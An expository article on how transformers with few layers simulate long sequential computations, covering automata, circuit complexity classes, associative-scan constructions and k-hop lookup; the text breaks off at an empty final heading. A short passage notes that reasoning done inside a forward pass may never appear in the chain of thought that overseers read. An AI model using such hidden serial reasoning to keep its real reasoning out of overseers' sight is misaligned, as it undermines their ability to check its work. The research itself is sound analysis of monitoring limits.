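# Parallel shortcut solutions that let shallow transformers mimic sequential computation

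## Layers, serial steps and finite automata

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends the whole row through a stack of layers. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and in ordinary use it yields one new token. Developers choose the number of layers before training, usually a few dozen, and that number stays the same whether the question is easy or hard. For example, GPT-2 Medium (2019) has 24 layers and the much newer Qwen3-8B has 36. *No Free Swap* (2026) included both models in its experiments on how many layers a network can lose.

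A transformer can solve some tasks that seem to need more serial steps than it has layers. Suppose someone shuffles a row of five cups a hundred times. A person following along updates the order after each shuffle, starting from the previous order, but a network with far fewer than 100 layers can give the final order in a single forward pass. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 inputs. On every finite system they tried, including shuffles of five objects, the best network gave the right state more than 99% of the time on fresh sequences. Memorization cannot explain this, because training covered at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found much the same in pretrained language models that they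 fine-tuned to give the order of five objects after each of 100 shuffles, without writing out intermediate steps.

Liu and colleagues report the best of 20 training runs, and their training was unstable. Both groups also trained their networks on the task they tested, so the results show what the architecture can do with practice, not how a general-purpose chatbot would handle the cups without it. Still, sixteen layers cannot carry out a hundred dependent steps one at a time, so the networks must be solving the task another way.

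### What a layer does

Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feedforward network.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. At position t, it computes a score for every position up to and including t and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes a weighted sum of the vectors (lists of numbers) that those positions supply:

output at t = Σ α(t, t′) · v(t′), summed over all t′ ≤ t

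Here v(t′) is the vector that position t′ supplies and α(t, t′) is its weight. In hard attention, nearly all the weight falls on one position, so attention roughly copies that position's vector. In soft attention, the weight is spread out, so attention averages over many positions. An even average over a string of 0s and 1s gives the share of 1s, and multiplying that share by the string's length gives the number of 1s. A layer usually runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel.

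The feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), applies the same weights to each position separately. It can transform the numbers that attention has gathered, for instance by turning a count into "even" or "odd". Attention and the MLP each add their output to what the position already held, so later layers can still use earlier results.

All positions go through layer 1 together, then layer 2, and so on. Attention in a layer can use only the outputs of the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones. A result that first appears in layer 20 can therefore feed layer 21 at any later position, but it cannot feed layer 5 at any position in the same pass.

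*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why depth limits a network that tracks something like the cups one input at a time. Each new state has to be in a higher layer than the state it came from, so the network eventually runs out of layers. In the step-by-step method that Li and colleagues describe, the order after shuffle t appears in layer t, so a hundred shuffles would take about a hundred layers. The restriction also affects ordinary language, as in Mozer and colleagues' example of a man who takes the day off, packs his fishing pole and drives to the bank. If the network settles on "river bank" only in the sixth layer, the first five layers at every later word can't use that conclusion, and a question about a cash machine may get the wrong answer.

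A recurrent neural network has no such limit. It passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so the number of serial steps grows with the length of the text. This makes training slow, because the network has to process the tokens in order. Transformers remove this token-to-token chain, which lets them process a whole text at once.

A transformer can pass results from its later layers back to its earlier ones through its own output. After each forward pass, the software appends the new token to the text, and the next pass takes the longer text as input. Once the network has written down a conclusion it reached in its later layers, that conclusion is available to layer 1, and the full stack can process it further. Chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, supports long computations because of this loop. In a standard transformer, it is the only route from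 later layers back to earlier ones (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*).

The swap task in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) illustrates the loop. Four letters sit in four numbered boxes, and the prompt lists between 2 and 24 swaps. In one condition, the model writes a line for every swap and restates the whole arrangement each time, so each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. In another, the model may write only the answer line, so nearly all the tracking has to happen inside the layers.

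### Depth and width

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. It can be smaller than the total number of operations. For example, adding eight numbers always takes seven additions. Adding them one at a time to a running total gives a serial depth of seven. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one remains, gives a depth of three, because the additions in each round don't depend on each other and can run in parallel.

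Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to whole networks. They break a network down into operations on at most two numbers and measure the longest path from input to output, counting a sum of n numbers as log₂ n steps. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, they get upper bounds from 4,490 steps for the smallest model they analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Much of this depth comes from the large sums within each layer, which helps explain why the figures are so much higher than the models' few dozen layers.

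Counting layers is good enough for most purposes. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of basic operations and give this approximation for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 36 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 36 × 80 = 2,880. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, but doubling the vector length raises it by only 5%. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth closely follows the layer count across open-weight models (Kimi-K3 is one exception) and has grown slowly in recent years. Developers of closed models publish less, but the paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier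 models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Width is how much a network computes in parallel within one layer, and it depends on the number of attention heads and the size of the feedforward network. Extra width lets a layer do more at once, but it does not lengthen the chain of sequential steps the network can perform. Sometimes, though, parallel work can be arranged so that a long chain is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of sequential steps it replaces.

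### Three small machines

To ask precisely when that is possible, one needs a precise description of a step-by-step process. The standard one is the semiautomaton: a finite set of states Q, a finite set of possible inputs Σ, and a rule δ that gives the next state from the present state and the next input. Starting from some state q₀, the inputs σ₁, σ₂, … produce the states

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t).

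Simulating the semiautomaton means computing the states q₁ to q_T for any sequence of T inputs. (An automaton is a semiautomaton with a rule for turning states into outputs.) Three examples are enough for almost everything that follows.

**Parity** works like a light switch. The state is 0 (off) or 1 (on). Input 1 flips the switch and input 0 leaves it alone, so δ(q, 1) = 1 − q and δ(q, 0) = q. If the switch starts off, it ends on exactly when the number of 1s in the input is odd.

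**The flip-flop** is a one-bit memory. Each input either sets it to one of its two values or leaves it unchanged, so its state is always the value set most recently.

The five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and each order is a state. The inputs are shuffles, or permutations, and the set of all 120 permutations of five objects is called S₅. Li and colleagues write a shuffle as a row of digits that gives each cup's new position. For example, 42315 moves the first cup to fourth place and the fourth cup to first, and leaves the others in place, so ABCDE becomes DBCAE.

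Following a system through a sequence of changes like this is called state tracking, and it also comes up in code and chess. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short program that assigns values to five variables, reassigns them line by line, and ends with a query for the value of one of them. Predicting the next token means tracking the variables. Another of the paper's examples is working out a chess position from a list of moves.

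It helps to think of each input as a function, because once the input is fixed, δ maps every possible state to a next state. "Flip" sends off to on and on to off. "Overwrite with the first value" sends both memory values to the first. A shuffle sends each of the 120 orders to another order. Each function can be written as a matrix of 0s and 1s with one row and one column per state, so running the semiautomaton amounts to repeated matrix multiplication.

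These functions compose, meaning that applying one and then another is also a function from states to states. Two flips combine into "leave alone", and two overwrites in a row have the same effect as the second alone. For the cups, the shuffle 42315 turns ABCDE into DBCAE, and 12534 then turns that into DBAEC. The single shuffle 32514 also turns ABCDE into DBAEC. A hundred shuffles likewise combine into one of the same 120, so the combined description never grows.

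Input order matters for only some of these machines. Flips can come in any order, since only their number counts. But the cups end up as EBDAC instead of DBAEC if 12534 comes before 42315. Order also matters for the flip-flop. Unlike the other two machines, it cannot run backwards, because an overwrite destroys the old value.

Composition also means that the calculation need not run from left to right. Anyone can work out the combined effect of shuffles 51 to 100 without knowing how the first 50 left the cups. Function composition is associative, so the grouping makes no difference as long as the order of the inputs stays the same. For example, (ab)(cd) gives the same result as ((ab)c)d. A network that records the effect of a stretch of inputs, rather than the resulting state, can therefore start on many stretches at once.

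### Circuits and the classes TC0, NC1 and P

Long before transformers, computer scientists used circuits to study whether such parallel work can always replace a long chain. A circuit is a network of simple gates joined by wires, with no loops. Bits enter on the input wires, each gate computes its output from the bits that reach it, and the answer comes out at the end. Depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and size is the number of gates. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. The classes below require the size to grow at most like a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Without some such limit, a shallow circuit could store the answer to every possible input.

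TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates may take any number of inputs and include threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1. One problem in TC0 is parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. One row of threshold gates checks whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. A second row uses those results to identify the exact count, and a final gate outputs 1 if that count is odd. The depth stays the same however long the string is. AND, OR and NOT gates alone cannot compute parity in constant depth at polynomial size. TC0 comes up often in work on transformers because, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, it contains everything a transformer of fixed depth can compute in one forward pass.

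In NC1, the depth can grow at most in proportion to the logarithm of n, and each gate takes at most two inputs. Evaluating a Boolean formula such as "(1 AND 0) OR 1" is in NC1, and so is finding the order of the five cups. Both problems are complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in the class can be translated into either one with little computation. TC0 lies within NC1, and most researchers believe it is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

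P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, even if each step depends on the one before. An example is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice where each action leads to the next situation with a known probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve this problem. This is also unproved, since no one has ruled out that TC0, NC1 and P are the same class.

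Developers and outside researchers read a model's chain of thought to find out how it reached an answer, but they can read only the steps the model writes. If a single forward pass can do the work of many steps, much of the reasoning may never appear in the text.

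## What counts as a shortcut

Liu and colleagues state their definition of a shortcut formally for a semiautomaton, such as the light switch or the five cups. For each input length T, suppose there is a network f_T that simulates it correctly on every possible sequence of T inputs. Let D(f_T) be the depth of that network. The family of networks f₁, f₂, f₃, … is a shortcut if

D(f_T) ≤ o(T).

The notation o(T), or "little-o of T", stands for a quantity that becomes a negligible fraction of T as T grows, so D(f_T) / T has to approach 0. A depth of √T qualifies, because 100 inputs take 10 layers and 10,000 inputs take 100 layers, so the ratio falls from 10% to 1%. A depth that is constant or grows with the logarithm of T also qualifies. A network that handled two shuffles per layer would have a depth of T/2, which does not qualify, because 100 shuffles would take 50 layers and 10,000 would take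 5,000, so the ratio would stay at 50%.

A network counts as a shortcut only if it gets every state right on every sequence of a given length, but each length can have its own network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, point out that the general method in Liu and colleagues' proof needs new weights for each length. They give a version with fixed weights that repeats a block of layers more times for longer inputs.

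### Why size matters

Liu and colleagues also limit a shortcut's size, because a giant lookup table would count as a shortcut if only depth mattered. Their condition is much like the one for circuits: the width of the attention and MLP parts should grow at most polynomially in the length T, the number of states and the number of possible inputs.

For the light switch, each input is a 0 or a 1, so a full table for 100 inputs needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Each additional input doubles the size of the table. For the cups, each input can be any of 120 shuffles, so a table for 100 inputs needs 120¹⁰⁰ entries, a number with 208 digits.

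Splitting the sequence into chunks reduces the number of entries needed in each lookup table. Each layer could look up the combined effect of the inputs in one chunk, and the layers would work through the chunks in order. The table below gives the number of entries each layer needs for a sequence of 100 inputs.

| Layers | Inputs per layer | Entries per layer, light switch | Entries per layer, five cups |
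|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 8 × 10²⁰⁷ |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | about 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 | 5 | 32 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 2 | 4 | 14,400 |

Ten layers with 1,024 entries each would be easy to build, so brute force works for the light switch at this length. It stops working as the sequence grows. With √T layers that each absorb √T inputs, a sequence of 10,000 bits takes 100 layers, each with a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries. For the cups, the same scheme is already infeasible at length 100.

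These figures assume that the network ignores the structure of the problem. For the light switch, only the number of flips matters, so with ten inputs a network has to distinguish only 11 cases instead of 1,024. Any sequence of ten shuffles has the same effect as one of the 120 possible shuffles, so a network can build up the combined effect from a table of 14,400 pairs. Polynomial-size shortcuts depend on regularities like these, whereas a full table would be just as large if the answers were random.

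The polynomial condition only describes growth, so it doesn't limit the size of any single network. A size of T¹⁵ is polynomial, but at T = 100 it equals 10³⁰, about as large as the full table for the light switch. To get a measure that applies to an actual model, Sheffield and colleagues replace the condition with a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ gates. The full table for 100 bits is about 10,000 times too big for that ceiling. Ten tables of 6 × 10²⁰ entries would fit under it, so the ceiling allows some brute-force solutions that the polynomial condition excludes. They deliberately set the ceiling high, at about a million times what they think current frontier models need, because complexity theorists doubt that a modest increase in width can generally allow a large reduction in depth.

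Brown-Cohen and colleagues also exclude giant tables, though they count depth differently. Their gates combine at most two numbers at a time, so even looking up an answer in a table for n inputs takes a depth of about n. A table is therefore not much shallower than a process with one step per input. It could be much shallower than a model that reads a short prompt and then runs through thousands of hidden steps, because the table's depth would depend only on the length of the prompt. They argue that the possibility of storing all of a model's answers is no reason to deny that the model is doing sophisticated serial reasoning. They also suggest that, for practical decisions, experts may need to judge which circuits are reasonable, since the size limit may miss other artificial cases.

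### Four meanings of the word

In machine learning, the term "shortcut" is usually more negative than it is here. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those in the real world. The title *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* is therefore easy to misread. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) is closer to the usual sense, pairing "shortcuts" with "shallow heuristics" that language models may use to predict the results of arithmetic problems.

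Four different things are called shortcuts, and the flip-flop, the one-bit memory from earlier, can illustrate each of them. Suppose a network has to report the bit's current value after a long sequence of inputs.

An exact computational shortcut finds the most recent input that set the bit and copies its value. This takes very little depth for inputs of any length, and the answer is always right. Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" in this sense.

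A lookup table stores every possible sequence with its correct answer, but each step has three possible inputs (set to 0, set to 1, leave alone), so each additional step triples the number of entries.

A heuristic might check only the last seven inputs and guess if none of them set the bit. If half of all inputs leave the bit alone, seven in a row do so once in 128 cases, so the heuristic is right more than 99% of the time. It can fail only after such a run, because otherwise the inputs it checks determine the answer.

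A statistical shortcut relies on a spurious cue. If the longer sequences in the training data all happened to end with the bit set to 1, a network could learn to predict the bit from the length, which would work only as long as the coincidence lasted. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists real cases. Models for diagnosing pneumonia or dementia relied on hospital identifiers or image quality, and models for predicting the quality of sheet-metal parts relied on production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal.

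An exact shortcut can become a statistical one if a network learns only part of it. Liu and colleagues make this point with parity. A transformer can solve parity by counting the 1s, but the step-by-step method never needs that count. Unless the network can extrapolate, it must learn separately whether each count is odd. In random sequences of 100 bits, a count of 80 or more turns up less than once in a billion. A network trained on a million sequences could therefore learn every common count and have no basis for answering when 85 of the bits are 1s. Its method would be sound in principle, but its success would depend on the test data resembling the training data, as with a spurious cue. A recurrent network that tracks only "on" and "off" avoids the problem because both states appear constantly in training.

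### Borderline cases

Some solutions are hard to place, and they give different kinds of evidence about the serial depth a task needs.

A network could store the result of every sequence of up to four shuffles of the five cups in a table of about 209 million entries. It would be correct on all of those sequences, but it would not be a shortcut, because the definition requires a correct network for every length. The table also doesn't show how much depth the task needs as sequences get longer, since any task has a table like this for short enough inputs. This matters for interpreting tests, because a model that solves four-shuffle puzzles in one forward pass may be looking up answers worked out when the table was filled in, without carrying out four steps or any substitute for them during that pass.

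A rule that is right on 99% of inputs is harder to interpret. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it, where "shallow" means constant depth and polynomial size. They then separate three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit gets every input right.
- It is average-case serial if every shallow circuit gets at least some fixed share of inputs wrong once the inputs are long enough.
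- It is maximally serial if no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long inputs.

He et al. note that even if a task is inherently serial, it may still have a shallow solution that fails on a vanishing share of inputs. Such a solution can be highly accurate even though a few inputs need much more depth.

A rule's 99% accuracy is not enough to determine how much depth a task needs. In one made-up puzzle, seven coin flips are followed by a long list of cup shuffles. The shuffles count only if all seven coins come up heads, and otherwise the cups stay in their starting order. Always answering with the starting order is right more than 99% of the time, because the shuffles count in only one puzzle in 128. But those remaining puzzles need as much depth as ordinary cup problems. Their share stays fixed as the list gets longer, so the puzzle is average-case serial. If the number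 of coins grew with the length of the list, that share would shrink towards zero. The seven-input rule for the flip-flop is about as accurate, even though the flip-flop has an exact solution of very low depth.

Accuracy of 99% would be much more informative for randomly chosen shuffles of five cups. He and colleagues use the group A₅, which contains the 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a shallow circuit's accuracy on long random sequences from A₅ can be at most about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. With all 120 shuffles, it can do slightly better by working out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even and choosing among the 60 orders that remain, but its accuracy stays below 2%. A method of constant depth and polynomial size that stayed at 99% on these sequences at every length would therefore disprove the widely held belief that TC0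 is smaller than NC1.

Tests on a sample of sequences also can't establish that a network is exact. Liu and colleagues prove that exact shallow solutions exist for the tasks their networks learned, but there are too many sequences to check whether a trained network gets all of them right, so the trained networks have not been shown to strictly meet the definition. Sheffield and colleagues make a similar distinction when they measure a model's depth. They allow a replacement circuit to differ in small ways, such as rounding or the order of additions, but they don't count a shallower model as computing the same function if it only matches the original's benchmark scores.

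The last case is a network that is exact up to one fixed length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, for any finite automaton that gives a yes-or-no answer, a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can give the right answer on every input of length n or less. This comes to 29 layers for 64 inputs, 33 layers for 100, and 77 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives slightly higher limits, 107 inputs for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80 layers, which correspond to the formula without the rounding.)

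Unlike the 99% rule, this result puts a firm upper limit on the depth a task needs at a given length. A transformer needs at most 33 layers, rather than one per input, to simulate any finite automaton on 100 inputs. But the result does not show that 33 layers are enough for longer inputs. A network that is exact up to 100 inputs could belong to a family whose depth grows slowly with length or to one whose depth stays constant. Telling which requires knowing how the required depth changes at greater lengths when the size stays polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a fixed number of layers can simulate the hardest automata at every length only if the width grows faster than any polynomial.

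For a real model, the limit may still be too high to matter. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the input lengths that 80 layers can handle as practically unbounded, but they prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

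## Combining steps in pairs: logarithmic depth

Seven rounds are enough to follow a hundred cup shuffles, because the combined effect of any stretch of shuffles is itself a single shuffle. In this method, called an associative scan, each position stores the combined effect of a block of inputs ending there, rather than the order of the cups. At first, each block contains one input. In each round, every position combines its block with the one just before it, so the blocks cover two inputs, then four, then eight. Hillis and Steele published the algorithm for parallel computers in 1986, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to transformers.

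Write h(t, l) for the function that position t stores after round l. Before the first round, h(t, 0) is the function for input t alone. The update is then

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1)

where the dot means "apply the left function, then the right one". The distance to the left block doubles each time: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Where no earlier block exists, the position keeps what it has. After round l, position t therefore covers the last 2^l inputs, or all the inputs so far if there are fewer than that.

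### Eight shuffles in three rounds

The table below shows the scan on eight shuffles of five cups, each written as a row of digits, as before. We combine two shuffles by following each cup through both. For example, 42315 moves the first cup to place 4, and 12534 moves whatever is in place 4 to place 3, so the combined shuffle, 32514, starts with 3.

| Position | Input | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
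|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42315 | 42315 | 42315 | 42315 |
| 2 | 12534 | 32514 | 32514 | 32514 |
| 3 | 21345 | 21534 | 31524 | 31524 |
| 4 | 23451 | 32451 | 42135 | 42135 |
| 5 | 15342 | 53421 | 35142 | 45132 |
| 6 | 31245 | 35241 | 25413 | 45321 |
| 7 | 12354 | 31254 | 42513 | 54321 |
| 8 | 52341 | 52314 | 34215 | 14325 |

Position 8 starts with its own shuffle, 52341. In round 1 it fetches 12354 from position 7 and gets 52314, the combined effect of shuffles 7 and 8. In round 2 it fetches 35241 from position 6, which covers shuffles 5 and 6, and gets 34215. In round 3 it fetches 42135 from position 4, which covers the first four shuffles, and gets 14325. This turns ABCDE into ADCBE, the same order that results from making the eight shuffles one at a time.

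That person would have reached the order EDCBA after seven shuffles. The scan also computes EDCBA, at position 7, but in the same round as the final answer and without using it to compute that answer.

A sequence of T inputs takes ⌈log₂ T⌉ rounds, which is 7 for 100 inputs, 10 for 1,024 and 20 for a million. Doubling the length adds one round. However, the total number of combinations is higher. The eight shuffles took 17 instead of 7, and 1,024 would take 9,217 instead of 1,023. This matters little for a transformer, since each layer processes every position anyway.

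### How a transformer can run the scan

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every semiautomaton. Writing |Q| for the number of states, it guarantees a transformer that gives the right state after each of T inputs, with

- depth O(log T),
- embedding dimension (the length of the vector at each position) and attention width O(|Q|),
- MLP width O(|Q|²).

Here O(…) means "at most proportional to" once the quantities are large. The full version of the theorem gives a depth of exactly ⌈log₂ T⌉, two attention heads per layer and vectors of 2|Q| + 2 numbers. For 100 shuffles of the five cups, which have 120 possible orders, this gives 7 layers and vectors of 242 numbers.

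The construction stores a function as a list that gives the next state for each current state. In a machine with three states, [1 1 2] sends states 1 and 2 to state 1, and state 3 to state 2. Each vector has room for two such lists, one for the position's own block and one for the block to its left. The two remaining numbers encode the position.

To fetch the left block, an attention head must attend to the position exactly 2^(l−1) places back. Liu and colleagues place the positions along a half-circle, with position t at an angle of πt/T. The attention score is highest when two angles match. One head compares the angles as they are, so each position attends to itself. The other head first applies a rotation of π·2^(l−1)/T, so each position attends to the one 2^(l−1) places to its left. Each layer has its own rotation built into its weights.

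Neighbouring positions have nearly equal angles, so their scores are also close. At length 100, a perfect match scores 1 and the next-best position scores about 0.9995. The construction therefore multiplies the scores by a factor that grows slightly faster than T², which puts nearly all the attention on the right position. The fetched numbers are then within 0.1 of the correct whole numbers, so the MLP can round them.

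The MLP also combines the two functions. Suppose the left block has the function g and the position's own block has f. For each state q, the new list must contain f(g(q)). The MLP has a unit for every pair of states q and q′, which outputs f(q′) if g(q) = q′ and 0 otherwise. Adding up the outputs for one q gives f(g(q)). Because there is a unit for each pair, the width is proportional to |Q|². A table of all possible pairs of functions would need |Q|^(2|Q|) entries, which is a 500-digit number for 120 states.

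After the last layer, each position reads the entry for the starting state from its list. That entry is the current state.

The width does not depend on T, so longer sequences need more layers and larger weights but no more units. The number of states is a much bigger problem. A program with 20 yes-or-no variables can be in 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and the general construction would need about 10¹² units in each layer to simulate it. Some machines allow a much shorter description. For example, five digits can describe a cup shuffle, whereas the general construction uses a list of 120 entries. But the theorem itself guarantees a practical network only for machines with few states.

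### One set of weights for every length

Liu and colleagues use a simpler transformer than those used in practice. They leave out residual connections, which add each layer's output to what the position already held, and they choose position codes to suit the look-backs. The rotations also depend on T, so each length needs its own weights.

Merrill and Sabharwal remove these restrictions. For an input of length n, their network repeats an eight-layer block ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, then applies nine final layers. A transformer that repeats a block is called a looped or universal transformer.

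Keeping the residual connections means that a layer can only add to a position's vector, so a result from one repetition would still be there in the next and interfere with it. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having later layers add the negative of any value the network no longer needs, which resets it to zero.

Reusing the weights creates another difficulty, because no layer can have its own fixed distance to look back, such as four places. The network instead marks positions as active or inactive, with all positions active at the start. In each repetition, every second active position combines its block with that of the active position before it and stays active, while the other active positions switch off. The instruction is then always to fetch from the nearest active position to the left, however far away that is.

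When the number of active positions is odd, the last one has no partner. A marker at the end of the input collects that position's block and places it in front of any blocks it collected earlier. For 100 shuffles, the marker collects a block of 4, then one of 32, then one of 64, which together give the effect of all 100. Finally, it checks whether the result takes the starting state to an accepting state, since the theorem concerns automata that accept or reject their input.

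Most of the eight layers in the block determine which positions stay active. At each position, the network counts the active positions up to that one and checks whether the count is even, using a general method for finding remainders that takes seven layers. A designer who builds a separate network for each length can skip this step, because the designer knows which round each layer belongs to. Each round then needs only four layers, which gives the formula from the previous section, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5. At length 100, this network has 33 layers, compared with 7 in Liu and colleagues' more idealized transformer. The difference comes from the extra layers needed to fetch, write and clear values.

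Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer is somewhat idealized. It uses hard attention, splitting the weight evenly among positions that tie for the highest score, and each layer can be set to read only certain parts of a vector.

The same approach works for any associative operation that a fixed number of layers can carry out on two items. If combining two items takes b layers, combining n items takes a number of layers proportional to b·log n. Multiplying a long list of matrices from a fixed finite set is one example. For matrices of arbitrary whole numbers, Merrill and Sabharwal say it is unclear whether logarithmic depth suffices, because they do not know whether a transformer can multiply even two of them in the required way.

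### Graph connectivity

Doubling also solves graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path of edges leads from one given vertex (point) in a graph to another. Chains of inference have this form. For example, if A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, then a path leads from A to D. No single finite automaton covers this problem, because the number of vertices can grow with the input and no fixed set of states is large enough for every graph.

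Merrill and Sabharwal's network computes B_l(i, j), which is true if a path of at most 2^l edges leads from vertex i to vertex j. At the start, B₀(i, j) is true if an edge joins i to j or if they are the same vertex. Each round then applies the rule

B_(l+1)(i, j) is true if, for some vertex k, both B_l(i, k) and B_l(k, j) are true.

The vertex k is a midpoint. Any path of at most eight edges has a vertex that splits it into two parts of at most four edges each. After seven rounds, the network has found every pair joined by a path of up to 128 edges.

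Each round takes two layers. The network has one position for every pair (i, j) and one for every triple (i, k, j). In the first layer, each triple fetches the values for (i, k) and (k, j) and checks whether both are true. In the second, each pair averages the results from its n triples, and an average above zero means a midpoint exists. The network also needs 17 layers at the start, mainly to work out which pair or triple each position stands for, and one at the end to read the answer. The total is 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n vertices, again with one set of weights for all sizes.

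Attention can average over many positions at once, so a single layer can check n midpoints. Circuits in NC1 also have logarithmic depth, but their gates take only two inputs, and they cannot solve connectivity for graphs with one-way edges unless NC1 equals NL. NL contains NC1, and most researchers believe it is larger.

Other constructions differ in their details but still need only logarithmic depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) uses the same doubling but writes the two given vertices in binary, where Merrill and Sabharwal write each as a run of identical tokens. Reading the binary numbers takes ⌈log N⌉ + 1 extra layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that attention can triple its range with each layer, reaching 3^L edges in L layers. Suppose each vertex starts with a list of all the vertices within r edges.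 Two vertices whose lists overlap are at most 2r edges apart, and attention can use the overlap as its score. Reading the other vertex's list then extends the range to 3r edges. A path of 100 edges takes five triplings instead of seven doublings.

### What a fixed number of layers can handle

These results concern networks whose depth grows with the input, but most transformers have a fixed number of layers. Turning the formulas round shows how long an input a given depth can handle. If inputs of length n need a·log₂ n + b layers, then d layers are enough for lengths up to

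n = 2^((d − b)/a).

Merrill and Sabharwal write this as 2^O(d), meaning the length can grow exponentially with the depth. With four layers per round, adding four layers doubles the length a network can handle.

Their introduction applies this to networks of 32 and 80 layers, the depths of a small and a large Llama 3.1 model. The table compares their figures with what each formula gives.

| Problem and formula | 32 layers | 80 layers |
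|---|---|---|
| Strings, as the introduction states | 107 | 440,000 |
| Strings, separate weights for each length: 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 | 64 | 262,144 |
| Strings, one set of weights for all lengths: 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 | 4 | 256 |
| Graph vertices, one set of weights for all sizes: 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 | 128 | 2.1 billion |

The introduction's figures for strings are too high because they ignore rounding. The proven lengths, 64 and 262,144, require weights designed for each length. With one set of weights for all lengths, the main theorem guarantees only lengths of 4 and 256. A different 32-layer network may well handle lengths above 4, but this construction does not prove it.

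The figures for graphs do follow from the theorem, but they count only layers. The construction also needs n³ padding tokens, which are blank tokens that give the network room to work. For 128 vertices, that is about 2.1 million tokens. For 2.1 billion vertices, it is about 10²⁸, far more than any computer could store, so an 80-layer model could not process such a graph even though it would be deep enough.

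### Following a chain of links

Some chains need far less room. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a lookup task they call k-hop induction heads. One hop works as follows: from the current letter, find the most recent earlier occurrence of the same letter and move to the letter just after it. In the string

d e c d b c a b a

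the last letter is an "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the first hop leads to that "b". The next hops lead to "c", "d" and "e". Each hop starts where the previous one ended, so a task with k hops seems to need k steps in sequence.

Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers is enough for k hops, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Two layers are enough to compute where one hop leads from each position. In the example, position 9 points to 8, 8 points to 6, 6 to 4, and 4 to 2. In the next layer, each position looks up the pointer stored at the position it points to. Position 9 now points to 6, two hops away, and position 6 points to 2. After one more layer, position 9 points to position 2, the "e", four hops away, so four hops take four layers in total. Each further layer doubles the number of hops.

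This is also function composition, but every step applies the same function, so each position needs to store only one pointer instead of the complete list of states in Liu and colleagues' construction. One attention head per layer and vectors of constant length are enough for text of any length. Sanford and colleagues allow the network to apply any function to a single position's vector, so their result limits the communication between positions but not the size of the MLPs.

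They also trained small transformers with 2 to 6 layers on the task, using strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet and up to 16 hops. Four layers did well up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16. The attention patterns often matched the intermediate pointers the proof uses. The experiment covers only a few doublings, but over that range an extra layer had about the effect the theorem predicts.

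The task also separates transformers from other designs. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network needs at least k layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the text. With fewer than k layers, and k small compared with N, the network's hidden state would have to be very large to keep every link it might later need. A transformer can instead use attention to look up any earlier position directly.

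### Rounds of parallel computation

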